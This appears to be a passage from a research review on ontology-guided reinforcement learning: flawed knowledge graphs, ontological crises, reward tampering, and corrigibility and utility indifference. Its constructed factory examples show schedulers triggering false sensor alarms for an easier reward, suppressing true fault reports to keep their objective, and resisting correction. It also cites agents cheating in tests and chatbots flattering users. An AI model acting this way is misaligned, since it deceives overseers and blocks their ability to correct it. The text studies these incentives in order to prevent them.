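Syed measured the area under each agent's learning curve, which is larger the sooner and more reliably the agent succeeds. Over thirty runs, it averaged 0.39 without the graph, 0.43 with the extra inputs, 0.65 with shaping and 0.69 with the mask. Syed then shuffled the graph so that it had the same number of facts but linked the wrong things. The average fell to 0.45 with shaping and 0.34 with the mask, so the agents had benefited from the graph's content and not just from an extra signal.

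The next table shows Syed's results from varying the three important facts, with fifteen runs for each case. An agent without the graph again scored 0.39. The last column, from a separate test with random movements, shows how often the mask blocked a chance to pick up the key or open the door.

| Important facts in the graph | Shaping | Mask | Essential actions blocked by the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
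| Three, all correct | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Two | 0.52 | 0.34 | 28.6% |
| One | 0.53 | 0.27 | 53.3% |
| None | 0.36 | 0.00 | 81.6% |
| Three, all false | 0.42 | 0.00 | 81.6% |

When the graph contained false facts, reward shaping did about as well as using no graph, but the action mask made the task impossible. The faulty mask disabled only 13% of actions, compared with 26% for the correct mask, but it disabled the ones the agent needed.

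A designer with a reliable graph might still choose the mask, because it helped more than shaping did in three other grids with keys or doors. An agent without the graph almost never succeeded in those grids. In two grids without keys or doors, the graph made little difference.

Syed also tried a softer mask, which makes an unsupported action less likely instead of impossible. It raised the success rate from 30% to 47% when the graph held one of the three facts, but lowered it from 100% to 89% when the graph held all three. With false facts, the agent still succeeded only 10% of the time.

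### What a missing fact means

The percentages of essential actions blocked with two, one and no facts left are close to one third, two thirds and all of 81.6%. We would expect this if the blocking came entirely from the absence of one particular fact and Syed chose at random which facts to delete. For example, suppose that 81.6% of the essential actions were chances to pick up the key, and that the mask blocked these whenever the fact "the agent can pick up keys" was missing. Deleting one of the three facts at random would remove that fact a third of the time.

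On this explanation, losing the fact about doors never led the mask to block anything. This is plausible because the mask disables an action on an object only if the graph contains some knowledge about that kind of action but doesn't connect it to that object. Without the fact about keys, the graph probably still listed other things the agent could pick up, such as balls, so the mask blocked the agent from picking up a key. Once the fact about doors was gone, the graph may have had nothing left about opening things, so the mask let the agent try to open doors.

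The two gaps correspond to two ways of reading a missing fact. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement is false if it doesn't follow from the stored facts. People read railway timetables this way. If no train is listed at 9:15, they assume there isn't one. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown. Databases usually follow the closed-world assumption, and description logics the open-world one.

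An agent has to either take an action or not, even when the ontology doesn't cover that action. The closed-world assumption treats anything not stated in the ontology as false, so an unlisted action is forbidden if the ontology lists what is allowed, but allowed if it lists what is forbidden.

| Missing fact | Closed-world reading | Open-world reading |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 17 can drill | It can't, so the scheduler may not send it drilling work | Unknown |
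| Machine 17 is under repair | It isn't, so the scheduler may use it | Unknown |

The open-world assumption treats a statement as unknown if the ontology neither proves nor disproves it, so someone has to add a rule for handling unknown cases. *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (2026) describes a system in which agents can change the world only through tools that the ontology declares, so they can't use a tool that was left out. OntoDeM's action masks remove the actions that the ontology's constraints rule out, so an action stays available if the constraint against it was left out. Ghanadbashi warns that omitting a critical constraint may let an infeasible action through.

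The right rule depends on the action. If machine 17 might start with its safety guard open, the scheduler should require positive evidence that the machine is safe. If the worst outcome is a badly drilled test piece, the scheduler can try the machine and find out. The ontology could record which rule applies to each kind of action, but someone would then have to keep that record correct as well.

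Agents that learn their own rules can end up with the same problem. *OntoAct* (2026) compares several agents in simulated worlds with altered rules. One of them, NeSyC, did badly in some runs because it had learned overly strict conditions for its actions. It could no longer find a plan, so it kept waiting.

### A medical test

Syed also tried to use real medical knowledge, in a graph of 59 medical concepts and 736 relations. The agent learned from records of 16,912 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its task was to decide when to give fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and its reward was +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not.

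The graph made no detectable difference. The estimated value of the learned treatment policy was 8.83 without the graph, 8.79 when it supplied extra inputs and 8.87 when it was used for shaping, each uncertain by about 0.3. A single run had suggested that shaping helped and the extra inputs did harm, but neither effect remained when Syed repeated the training. Syed did not test a mask, because building a clinically valid one would have been a large project in itself.

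Incomplete knowledge may explain the result. The agent relied on five medical concepts, and two of them, tissue hypoxia and organ dysfunction, had no relations in the graph. But the estimates came from old records, and researchers disagree about how well such estimates predict what would happen to patients. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the graph helps.

The grid experiments have a different weakness. Syed falsified each fact independently, whereas errors in real ontologies are often related. For instance, a modeller who misunderstands how a factory measures time might get every property involving time wrong.

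### When slower learning is too slow

The shaping theorem guarantees that false knowledge cannot change the best policy, but the agent still has to find that policy. With a simpler learner, tabular Q-learning, Syed's shaping reduced the success rate from 37% to 3% even when the graph was correct. Syed also tried smaller shaping rewards, but the agent almost never succeeded at any size.

Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (2016), studied an agent with a partly false plan. The agent collects flags in a maze of rooms and halls and earns a reward of 100 for each flag it brings to the exit. The plan lists the rooms to visit and the flags to pick up, and the agent's potential rises with each step of the plan it completes.

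If such a plan includes a flag that doesn't exist, the steps after it can also stop guiding the agent. In the paper's example, the plan sends the agent to room C for a nonexistent flag, then to room A for a real one. Every later step requires the agent to have the room C flag as well as whatever comes next. The agent can never get that flag, so its potential stops rising at the room C step, and it gets no guidance towards the flag in room A.

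They gave the agent a way to correct the plan while it learned:

1. After each attempt, the agent updates a confidence value for every flag, which is the number of times it has found the flag divided by the number of times it has failed to.
2. If this falls below 0.3, meaning that the agent has found the flag in fewer than about 23% of its attempts, it marks the flag for checking.
3. The next time it enters the room where the flag should be, it stops learning and searches the whole room.
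4. If the flag isn't there, the agent deletes it from its knowledge and a planner makes a new plan.

Experiments tested this with one, two and three false flags, running each case ten times for 50,000 attempts. After a few hundred poor attempts, the agent that could revise its knowledge did as well as one that had the correct plan from the start. The agent that couldn't revise its knowledge was still doing worse at the end. Its best policy was the same throughout, as the theorem requires, but it didn't find that policy within 50,000 attempts. Results were similar with up to eight false flags.

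The method removes false facts but doesn't add missing ones. The agent can check a flag listed in the plan by searching the room where it should be, but it has no reason to search any particular room for a flag the plan omits. The search also requires a maze that doesn't change and a simulation that lets the agent jump back to an earlier position. A robot in a real building would need another way to check the plan.

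Knowledge that used to be right can be harder to correct, because the agent has good reason to trust it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a text game where a model has to remove obstacles, each with a usual tool, such as a key for a chest. Normally the usual tool works 80% of the time. In a changed world it never works, and another tool does. A failed attempt produces the same response in either world, so a single failure might be bad luck.

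Suppose an agent initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the world has changed. If failures are independent, it should raise this to 36% after one failure with the key, 74% after two and 93% after three. An agent that reasoned like this would soon try the hammer. But reinforcement learning can only reward using the hammer once the agent has succeeded with it. Across 400 training runs, the models' chance of learning to switch depended on how many batches of attempts were likely to include at least one success with the new tool. A model that was very sure of the old rule might produce hardly any such batches.

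When an ontology guides exploration, an outdated fact can slow learning even if the reward is correct. For example, if the ontology always steers the agent towards the key to a door, the agent may learn very slowly that the lock is broken. Occasionally trying actions that the ontology doesn't recommend would help, as long as they are safe.

### A false label

The reward did not depend on the knowledge in any of these experiments. In the grid, the agent still received its reward for reaching the goal when the graph was false. In the Dublin method, however, a belief label determines the reward itself, so the shaping theorem offers no protection if the label is wrong.

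Suppose the workshop robot's ontology wrongly lists carrying a part as bad. This constructed example compares three uses of that entry. The returns cover the time up to the first delivery, with γ at 0.9 as before.

| Use of the mistaken entry | Robot's best behaviour | Return that the robot reports |
|---|---|---|
| A potential of −1 while carrying a part, with the designer's reward | Deliver a part from the far store | 0.53 |
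| A mask that forbids picking up parts, with the designer's reward | Never deliver anything | 0 |
| A label that replaces the designer's reward with −1 for each step spent carrying a part | Never deliver anything | 0, the highest it can get |

The mask and the label both stop deliveries. With the mask, anyone who looks at the robot's reward can see that it is getting none. With the label, the robot gets a perfect score, and more training would only make it avoid parts more reliably. People could discover the mistake by counting deliveries, as the Dublin group counted late orders in the factory test. But if the agent derives a new reward at run time, people may not have chosen a separate measure to check it against.

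Mistakes in labels are also likely to add up. If each of the 22 labelled properties in the factory ontology independently had a 2% chance of being mislabelled, there would be a 36% chance of at least one mistake.

Voting gives some protection. The next table shows what happens with orders A, B and C if one label is reversed. It uses the Dublin group's interpretation of the original labels.

| Reversed label | Due-date learner | Waiting-time learner | Priority learner | Result |
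|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | A | A |
| Due date | C | B | A | Tie |
| Waiting time | A | A | A | A |
| Priority | A | B | C | Tie |

A single wrong label never wins the vote here, but in two of the three cases the result is a tie, which the published method has no rule for breaking. The version without voting uses only the due-date reward at this point, so if the due-date label were wrong, the scheduler would choose C, the least urgent order.

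*Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* calls for a study of wrong labels. No one seems to have done one yet, though it would be simple. Researchers could reverse one label at a time, retrain the scheduler and count the late orders, then do the same with pairs of labels. They could also find out which mistakes don't show up in the usual factory measures.

The nearest existing work deals with mistakes about events. In the method of Parac and colleagues, the agent keeps a probability for each state its reward machine might be in, and updates these probabilities as it receives unreliable reports. At the end of an attempt, it compares them with the actual outcome (reaching the goal, hitting a dead end or running out of time). A mismatch suggests that the reward machine is wrong, and the agent can learn a new one.

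This works because the agent can tell from its environment whether it reached the goal. The flag-collecting agent could similarly search a room. But an agent can't check a label on waiting time by searching the factory, because the label expresses what the designer wants. The agent needs evidence from people, such as an answer to a question or a complaint about a late order.

### When the concepts change

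An ontology can also become outdated because its concepts no longer fit. If an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one, a goal that people wrote in terms of the old model may no longer have a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" broadly to mean an agent's whole model of the world.

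His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, so it has to work out what its goal refers to in that model.

De Blanc proposes translating the new model's states back into the old ones. The utility function U assigns a value to each old state. The agent looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state. The value of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

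The agent chooses φ, together with a second map ψ from old states to new ones, so that it can use each model to reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. It translates a state of the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares the observations the two models predict. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and the agent picks the maps with the smallest total.

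He tested this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that there are five positions. After ten searches from random starting points, the best map was approximately this:

| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
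| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, which is now position 5. That agrees with common sense, but this goal was easy to translate. If the goal had been to stand in old position 3, the same map would give new position 4 a value of 1 and new position 3 a value of about a half. Whether that is right depends on why someone wanted the agent there. If old position 3 was next to a light switch, the agent needs to know where the switch is, and the map doesn't use that information.

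De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A deeper limitation becomes clear when one concept splits into two.

### One concept becomes two

In this constructed example, a factory's old model treats an unfinished order as either waiting, which carries a penalty of 1 point a minute, or in process, which carries none. The factory then starts painting some of its products. A new model divides waiting into queueing for a free machine and drying while the paint sets.

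If φ treats drying as waiting, the agent loses 1 point for each minute of drying. But drying is also a little like processing, because it ends by itself after a fixed time. If φ assigns it to "waiting" with a probability of 0.3 and to "in process" with a probability of 0.7, the agent loses 0.3 points a minute. Both penalties depend on how orders move through the factory. The designer might say that drying should carry no penalty, or that cutting it short should carry a large one because the paint will peel.

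Under the Dublin method, if a modeller adds drying time to the ontology as a kind of waiting time, it would inherit the negative label that waiting time already has. The agent would then be rewarded for shortening drying time, although nobody had decided that drying was bad.

A perfect translation would not prevent this. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a "linear ontology translation", which recovers the features in one ontology as weighted sums of the features in another. Here the old waiting time is queueing time plus drying time, so an order that queues for 20 minutes and dries for 40 has waited for 60. The translation preserves the old goal exactly, and the agent keeps trying to reduce the total. This is a problem because the designer chose that goal before any orders involved drying paint.

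Moving to a smaller ontology can lose information. *Automating Transfer of Robot Task Plans using Functorial Data Migrations* (2024) uses maps between ontologies to transfer plans between a kitchen and a simpler blocks world, where several kinds of kitchen object correspond to the single concept "block". When a plan moves from the kitchen to the blocks world, attributes such as mass and temperature may disappear unless someone adds them to the smaller ontology. Without them, a rule against touching hot pans could not be expressed there.

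Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts are certain to survive a change of model. They consider a hidden variable that one agent uses to explain several observations, and prove that it is guaranteed to be a function of another agent's hidden variables only if it meets two conditions:

- Once the agent knows the variable, the observations give no further information about one another.
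- The agent can work out the variable from any one of the observations.

Temperature is their standard example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, distant regions are related only through that temperature, and measuring any region reveals it. De Blanc's temperature goal may therefore be easier to translate than it seems. If a photograph of a bicycle is divided into small patches, the bicycle's colour meets the second condition, since any patch shows the colour.

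The result still holds approximately when a concept only roughly meets the two conditions. But the theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions about observations, and an agent often replaces its model because the old one predicted something wrongly. De Blanc's two corridor models, for example, predict different observations after three steps to the right from the left-hand end. The theorem also doesn't cover the value of concepts, so an agent could translate "drying time" perfectly and still not know whether to shorten it.

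Revising the ontology regularly is therefore only part of the remedy. Ghanadbashi recommends updating ontologies with experts' help, and suggests separate ontologies for different "modes of operation", such as a flood or a power cut. People could prepare and check these in advance for emergencies they can foresee. For other changes, it would be sensible to suspend any label or limit on a concept that has split, merged or disappeared until someone confirms what should replace it. Meanwhile, the agent could keep to behaviour that people had already approved, if that was still safe.

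De Blanc considers avoiding the translation problem by defining the goal in terms of the signals the agent receives, which don't change when its model does. He rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The agent might also try to manipulate the system that produces the signal.

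## Does the agent gain from influencing its own objective?

An agent can make its task easier without altering the reward signal. If its observations or actions help determine which reward function it is given next, it may be able to influence the choice towards one that gives more reward. Whether it gains from doing so depends on how it adds up future reward.

### A scheduler with an oversensitive sensor

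In this constructed example, a factory scheduler normally earns 1 point for each order finished on time and can finish six in an eight-hour shift. When the sensors report a high failure rate, it switches to a reward for protecting the machines, 10 points a shift minus 1 for each hour they run. This reward applies for the next three shifts, until an engineer inspects the machines. The scheduler can earn the full 10 points each shift by leaving them idle.

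One machine's sensor wrongly reports a failure whenever the machine handles a heavy order. If the scheduler sends all the heavy orders to that machine during the first shift, the false reports trigger the switch. Because of the interruptions, the scheduler finishes five orders instead of six.

| How the scheduler counts reward | Avoiding the false alarm | Causing it |
|---|---|---|
| Each shift by the reward then in force | 4 × 6 = 24 | 5 + 3 × 10 = 35 |
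| All four shifts by its present reward | 24 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Only as far as the switch | 6 | 5 |

A scheduler that judges each shift by the reward in force at the time gives up an order to raise a false alarm that switches it to an easier reward, and the factory then produces nothing for three shifts. If the scheduler judges all four shifts by its present reward, it doesn't raise the false alarm, because it predicts that it would leave the machines idle after the switch.

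A scheduler that plans only as far as the switch also avoids the alarm, but only because causing it would mean finishing one fewer order. If the machine with the bad sensor were also the fastest, and using it let the scheduler finish a seventh order, the scheduler would use it and cause the alarm.

Designers often intend the agent to count the reward it earns after its objective switches. The workshop robot, for example, fetches a part because it can then earn a reward at the bench. This causes problems when two rewards serve different aims and nobody has compared their sizes.

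The Dublin labels make this likely. If the reward is the labelled property, or minus the property where the label is negative, then a reward for working time can never be below zero, and a reward for reducing waiting time can never be above zero. A scheduler that added up both rewards would gain by staying in states with positive labels and leaving states with negative ones, regardless of what the factory needed.

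### Reward machines and separate learners

The standard methods of Toro Icarte and colleagues learn across all the states of a reward machine, so they count the reward earned after a switch. With their technique of learning about every reward-machine state from each step, the scheduler could learn the benefit of a false alarm before one has happened. For example, whenever the machines being scheduled stood idle for lack of orders, the scheduler would also learn how much reward idleness earns under the protective reward.

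Their hierarchical method is only partly short-sighted. A higher-level policy chooses among the hurried sub-policies and learns from the rewards that come after the switch, so it could still choose to cause the alarm to get the 30 points that follow.

The job-shop system has a separate learner for each machine state and no higher-level policy. A learner that receives only its own reward has no direct reason to hand over to a learner whose reward is easier to earn. However, *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* doesn't specify which learner receives the fixed reward of 1 for each move between states. If the learner handing over receives it, then in the example, causing the alarm would be worth 6 to the scheduler that looks only as far as the switch, the same as avoiding it, and a reward of 2 would make causing the alarm the better choice.

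The Dublin group did not test its agents for this behaviour, and the job-shop experiment gave the scheduler little opportunity for it, because the scheduler's decisions always come in the same order. The settings also fix the machines' average time between failures at 500, 1,000 or 2,000 units, and none of the rewards used in the test depends on the failure rate. The incentive in the example therefore follows from the methods' arithmetic, and nobody has observed it in the published system. Testing for it would require a switch that the scheduler could trigger with little loss.

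### Learning a reward while trying to earn it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. A learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h), where h is the agent's complete history of actions and observations. The agent tries to score well on whichever reward function it ends up with.

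For any history, e(h) is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. There are three important definitions:

- A process is **riggable** if the agent's policy can change the expected value of e(h).
- It is **unriggable** if, from any point in the history, this expected value is the same for every policy.
- It is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Formally, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where the sum runs over the possible environments μ.

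Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

| What the parents would answer | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The same thing, but the child doesn't know what | Uninfluenceable |
| Either career with equal probability, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
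| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child picks a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother also takes away 1 point, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her and gets 9 points instead of 1, even though asking the father would score higher on either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a sacrifice if the process is unriggable. Every riggable process can lead to one if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

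An unriggable process can still give an agent an incentive to behave badly. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded for losing. The probability of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable, but the agent gains by reversing the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

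Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process has the same average rewards, and so the same optimal behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. But the equivalent process may use rewards that nobody would choose. In the example where the parents answer independently, one of these rewards is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

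They also trained agents with Q-learning on a small grid containing the mother, the father, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. They then compared a standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, which was rewarded according to what it would have learned by going straight to her.

| Parents' answers | Best policy for the standard agent | Reward it counts | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
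|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother for an answer it could already predict, because the reward changes only when the agent hears it. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids hearing the answer, because staying uncertain lets it count half the value of the money.

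The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. If someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward a person writes down in an hour, the agent can gain by writing it down itself. It can't gain this way if its reward is what the person would have written had the agent been switched off.

### Labels that depend on observations

The agent's observations determine which labels in an ontology apply, so the agent may be able to influence its reward even though the labels already exist. Deducing a reward this way may therefore not be as much safer than asking a parent as it looks. Suppose that in the sensor example an ordinary shift has a 10% chance of triggering the protective reward, while sending heavy orders to the bad sensor raises this to 90%. The scheduler's routing then changes the reward it should expect, so the process is riggable.

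In the Dublin method, a property produces a reward only if the agent observes it. An agent that could choose where to look might therefore avoid penalties for waiting times by not observing them. The job-shop scheduler can't do this because it has to visit every location in turn.

A designer could make the process in the sensor example uninfluenceable by basing the reward on either the machines' condition at the engineer's last inspection or the failure rate that the sensors would have reported under the old scheduler. The new scheduler would then gain nothing from a false alarm. But neither reward would respond if the new scheduler really did wear out a machine during its shift, which is when the machine needs protection.

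A single reward that gives points for orders and deducts points for each real failure would probably be better here. The scheduler would then have no change of objective to aim for, though someone would still have to decide how many orders a failure is worth.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". This is a difficulty for the view that people should edit the agent's rules while it works, because an agent that can predict a foreman's edits may gain by influencing them.

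### Preserving the present objective

An agent that judges the future by its present objective has the opposite problem, because it may resist changes that people want. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three kinds of agent that can change their own utility function:

- A **hedonistic** agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
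- A **realistic** agent uses its present utility function, and predicts that a change to it would change its own behaviour.
- An **ignorant** agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its behaviour would stay the same.

To see the difference, suppose one of the factory's machines really is wearing out and its sensor will report this at the end of the first shift. The scheduler can prevent the report by sending orders elsewhere, but it loses one order by doing so. The table gives the points for acting, followed by the points for doing nothing.

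| Scheduler | Causing the false alarm | Suppressing the true report |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 35 against 24, so it causes it | 23 against 36, so it lets the report through |
| Realistic | 5 against 24, so it doesn't | 23 against 6, so it suppresses the report |
| Ignorant | 23 against 24, so it doesn't | 23 against 24, so it lets the report through |

The realistic scheduler would give up as many as 17 orders to stop the report, because its current reward counts only orders and it predicts that it would process none after the switch.

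The 2016 paper proves a general result for each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that assigns the maximum value to everything. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may modify itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under its original utility function.

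This supports an argument by Stephen Omohundro that a sufficiently intelligent agent will try to preserve its goal, but only for agents that can predict the effects of changing it. The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function don't depend on its modifications, and it doesn't cover interference with the agent's inputs. A realistic chess agent has no reason to replace its goal of winning, but it might still gain by altering the program that reports who won.

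Everitt and colleagues treat resistance to correction as a serious drawback of realistic agents. Such an agent will try to keep its original utility function even if that function is wrong. It may also gain by stopping its own learning if learning works by changing the utility function.

### When influence counts as tampering

The later paper *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with its reward function if it changes the function by violating an assumption the designer relied on. The workshop robot therefore doesn't tamper when it picks up a part and begins to receive a new reward. A scheduler that causes a false alarm does tamper if the designer assumed that the reports would reflect the machines' real condition.

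The paper's main example is a grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants the agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent visits them, and the agent can also change the settings itself. The results below come from working out the best behaviour for each type of agent, not from training agents.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
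| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Sets the reward to count both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward and anticipates changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward and ignores future changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the intended reward | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

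The analysis uses causal diagrams. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of causes leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because a link in the chain may have no effect in practice.

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence that function if two assumptions hold. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent, and the reward must depend on the state of the world, not on the reward settings. An ontology can easily break the first assumption. If the protective setting also calls a mechanic, the scheduler may gain by triggering it, because repaired machines finish more orders. The reward function may also affect the world through other programs that use the same labels.

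Ignoring changes also has drawbacks, because the agent does nothing to protect its objective from accidents and doesn't prepare for changes it could have predicted. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to guard the objective or to let people change it. They also suggest that some versions of SARSA may naturally anticipate changes, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them. Ghanadbashi used both algorithms for the traffic lights, so those experiments would be a convenient place to look for this difference.

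An agent that treats corrections as evidence about its objective, as in inverse reward design, gains from influencing them only by making them more informative. More informative corrections are usually welcome, although the agent might interrogate people to get them. It may also ignore a genuine correction if its model of how people give corrections is wrong.

### When people's preferences change

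So far, the designer's aims have stayed the same while the agent's objective changed. But the agent can also affect what people want. For example, a scheduler that shows managers a daily figure for machine utilisation might lead them to care more about keeping machines busy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this as a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has a family of reward functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), instead of one, where θ stands for everything that affects a person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the person's next θ, so an action can change both.

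In their example, a recommender system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under his original preferences, Bob rates the first such recommendation −100. Once he has changed, he rates each further one +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, influencing him increases the total over any period longer than two steps. Bob's original and later preferences have different optimal policies, so someone has to decide which preferences should count.

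Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

| What the AI system maximises | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction of the person's preferences at each moment | It may pay to change the preferences |
| Satisfaction of their final preferences | Even more reason for influence, since earlier objections don't count |
| Satisfaction of their initial preferences | It may lock these in or make the person miserable later |
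| Satisfaction of the preferences they would have had without the system | It can't help them improve on these, and may still influence them |
| Satisfaction at each moment, provided preferences develop as they would have without the system | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | It may still use influence that works quickly, and it plans badly |
| Satisfaction of one chosen set of preferences | Someone must choose, and the system may still push the person away from them |
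| Improvement by every set of preferences the person could have, compared with doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The drawback of using initial preferences is perhaps the least obvious. Carroll and colleagues describe a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him writing, however unhappy he gets.

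Planning over a shorter period reduces some kinds of influence and makes others worse. A system can't carry out a ten-step plan to change someone's mind if it looks only five steps ahead. But clickbait works in a single step, and a short-sighted system ignores the trust it loses later. For a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions, the paper proves that a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will have an incentive to use influence if it plans far enough ahead and the influence leads to a higher average reward in the long run.

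The last row of the table is the most cautious option, but what it allows depends on what "doing nothing" means, as the sensor example shows. Suppose one manager cares only about orders and another only about protecting the machines. If doing nothing means leaving the machines idle, any work makes things worse for the second manager, so the factory has to stay shut. If it means keeping the old scheduler, which finishes five orders in eight hours, then a new one that finishes six in the same time is acceptable to both.

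### Making the agent indifferent

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. They study an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down safely when someone presses the button, but have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should also pass this behaviour on to any subsystems it creates.

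One proposed remedy is utility indifference, which pays the agent a compensation so that it gains nothing from influencing the switch. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the agent should want to keep the switch itself working, even if it can modify itself. LessWrong's *Utility indifference* gives a formula from a report by Stuart Armstrong. If the agent's utility function is X before the switch and Y after it, then

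- without the switch, the agent receives X;
- with the switch, it receives Y + c, where c is the best expected value of X minus the best expected value of Y.

In the sensor example, the last three shifts are worth 18 points under the reward for orders and 30 under the protective one, so c is −12. A false alarm is now worth 5 + 30 − 12 = 23, compared with 24 for avoiding it. Letting the true report through is worth 6 + 30 − 12 = 24, compared with 23 for suppressing it. The scheduler therefore has no reason to cause the false alarm or hide the real problem.

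The compensation has to match the circumstances. If someone fixes it at −12 in advance and only two orders arrive per shift, the three later shifts are worth 6 points without the switch and 18 with it, so the scheduler gains from a false alarm. If there is enough work and capacity for ten orders per shift, those shifts are worth 30 without the switch and 18 with it, so the scheduler gains by hiding real wear. According to LessWrong, fixed adjustments fail because people can't foresee the best policies the agent will find.

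Even perfect compensation only makes the agent indifferent to the switch, not reluctant to trigger it. If the machine with the bad sensor lets the scheduler finish seven orders in the first shift, causing the alarm is worth 7 + 30 − 12 = 25, which is more than 24. An indifferent agent also has no reason to maintain equipment that matters only after the switch. For example, it might let an emergency brake rust because the compensation cancels any later benefit of a working brake.

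Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they examined had been shown to meet all their requirements. Another approach is to make shutdown the agent's goal, but they worried that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. The scheduler that causes a false alarm to get an easier reward shows why this worry is reasonable. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) argues that designers can overcome the problem of manipulation.

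Compensation can work even when the agent is sure of its action, unlike the uncertainty in the off-switch game. This is useful if the agent's confidence is misplaced. But someone has to specify in advance which switches the agent should be compensated for, and the designer may not know all of them in a system that derives new rewards from an ontology at run time.

### How far the evidence goes

Armstrong and colleagues trained grid agents that learned to avoid a question, or to choose whom to ask, when doing so increased their reward. This confirms that the incentive can shape learned behaviour. But the agents had only 36 possible states and could find the best policy by repeated trial, so the experiment doesn't show how often a more complicated system would discover such an opportunity.

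Evidence from systems in ordinary use is harder to interpret. Carroll and colleagues point to chatbots that flatter their users and recommender systems that promote clickbait. Both are consistent with an incentive to influence people's judgements, but a chatbot may flatter only because people gave similar answers high ratings in training. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to test whether the chatbot flatters more when flattery can change the person's later ratings.

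In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues thought that most reinforcement learning agents of the time were incapable of serious tampering. That is less reassuring now, because recent agents often found and used opportunities to cheat in tests by Phan and colleagues. These results don't establish that the agents would try to change their objective, since cheating at a task leaves the objective as it was. But an agent that can find a colleague's file could probably also find out which sensor determines its next reward.
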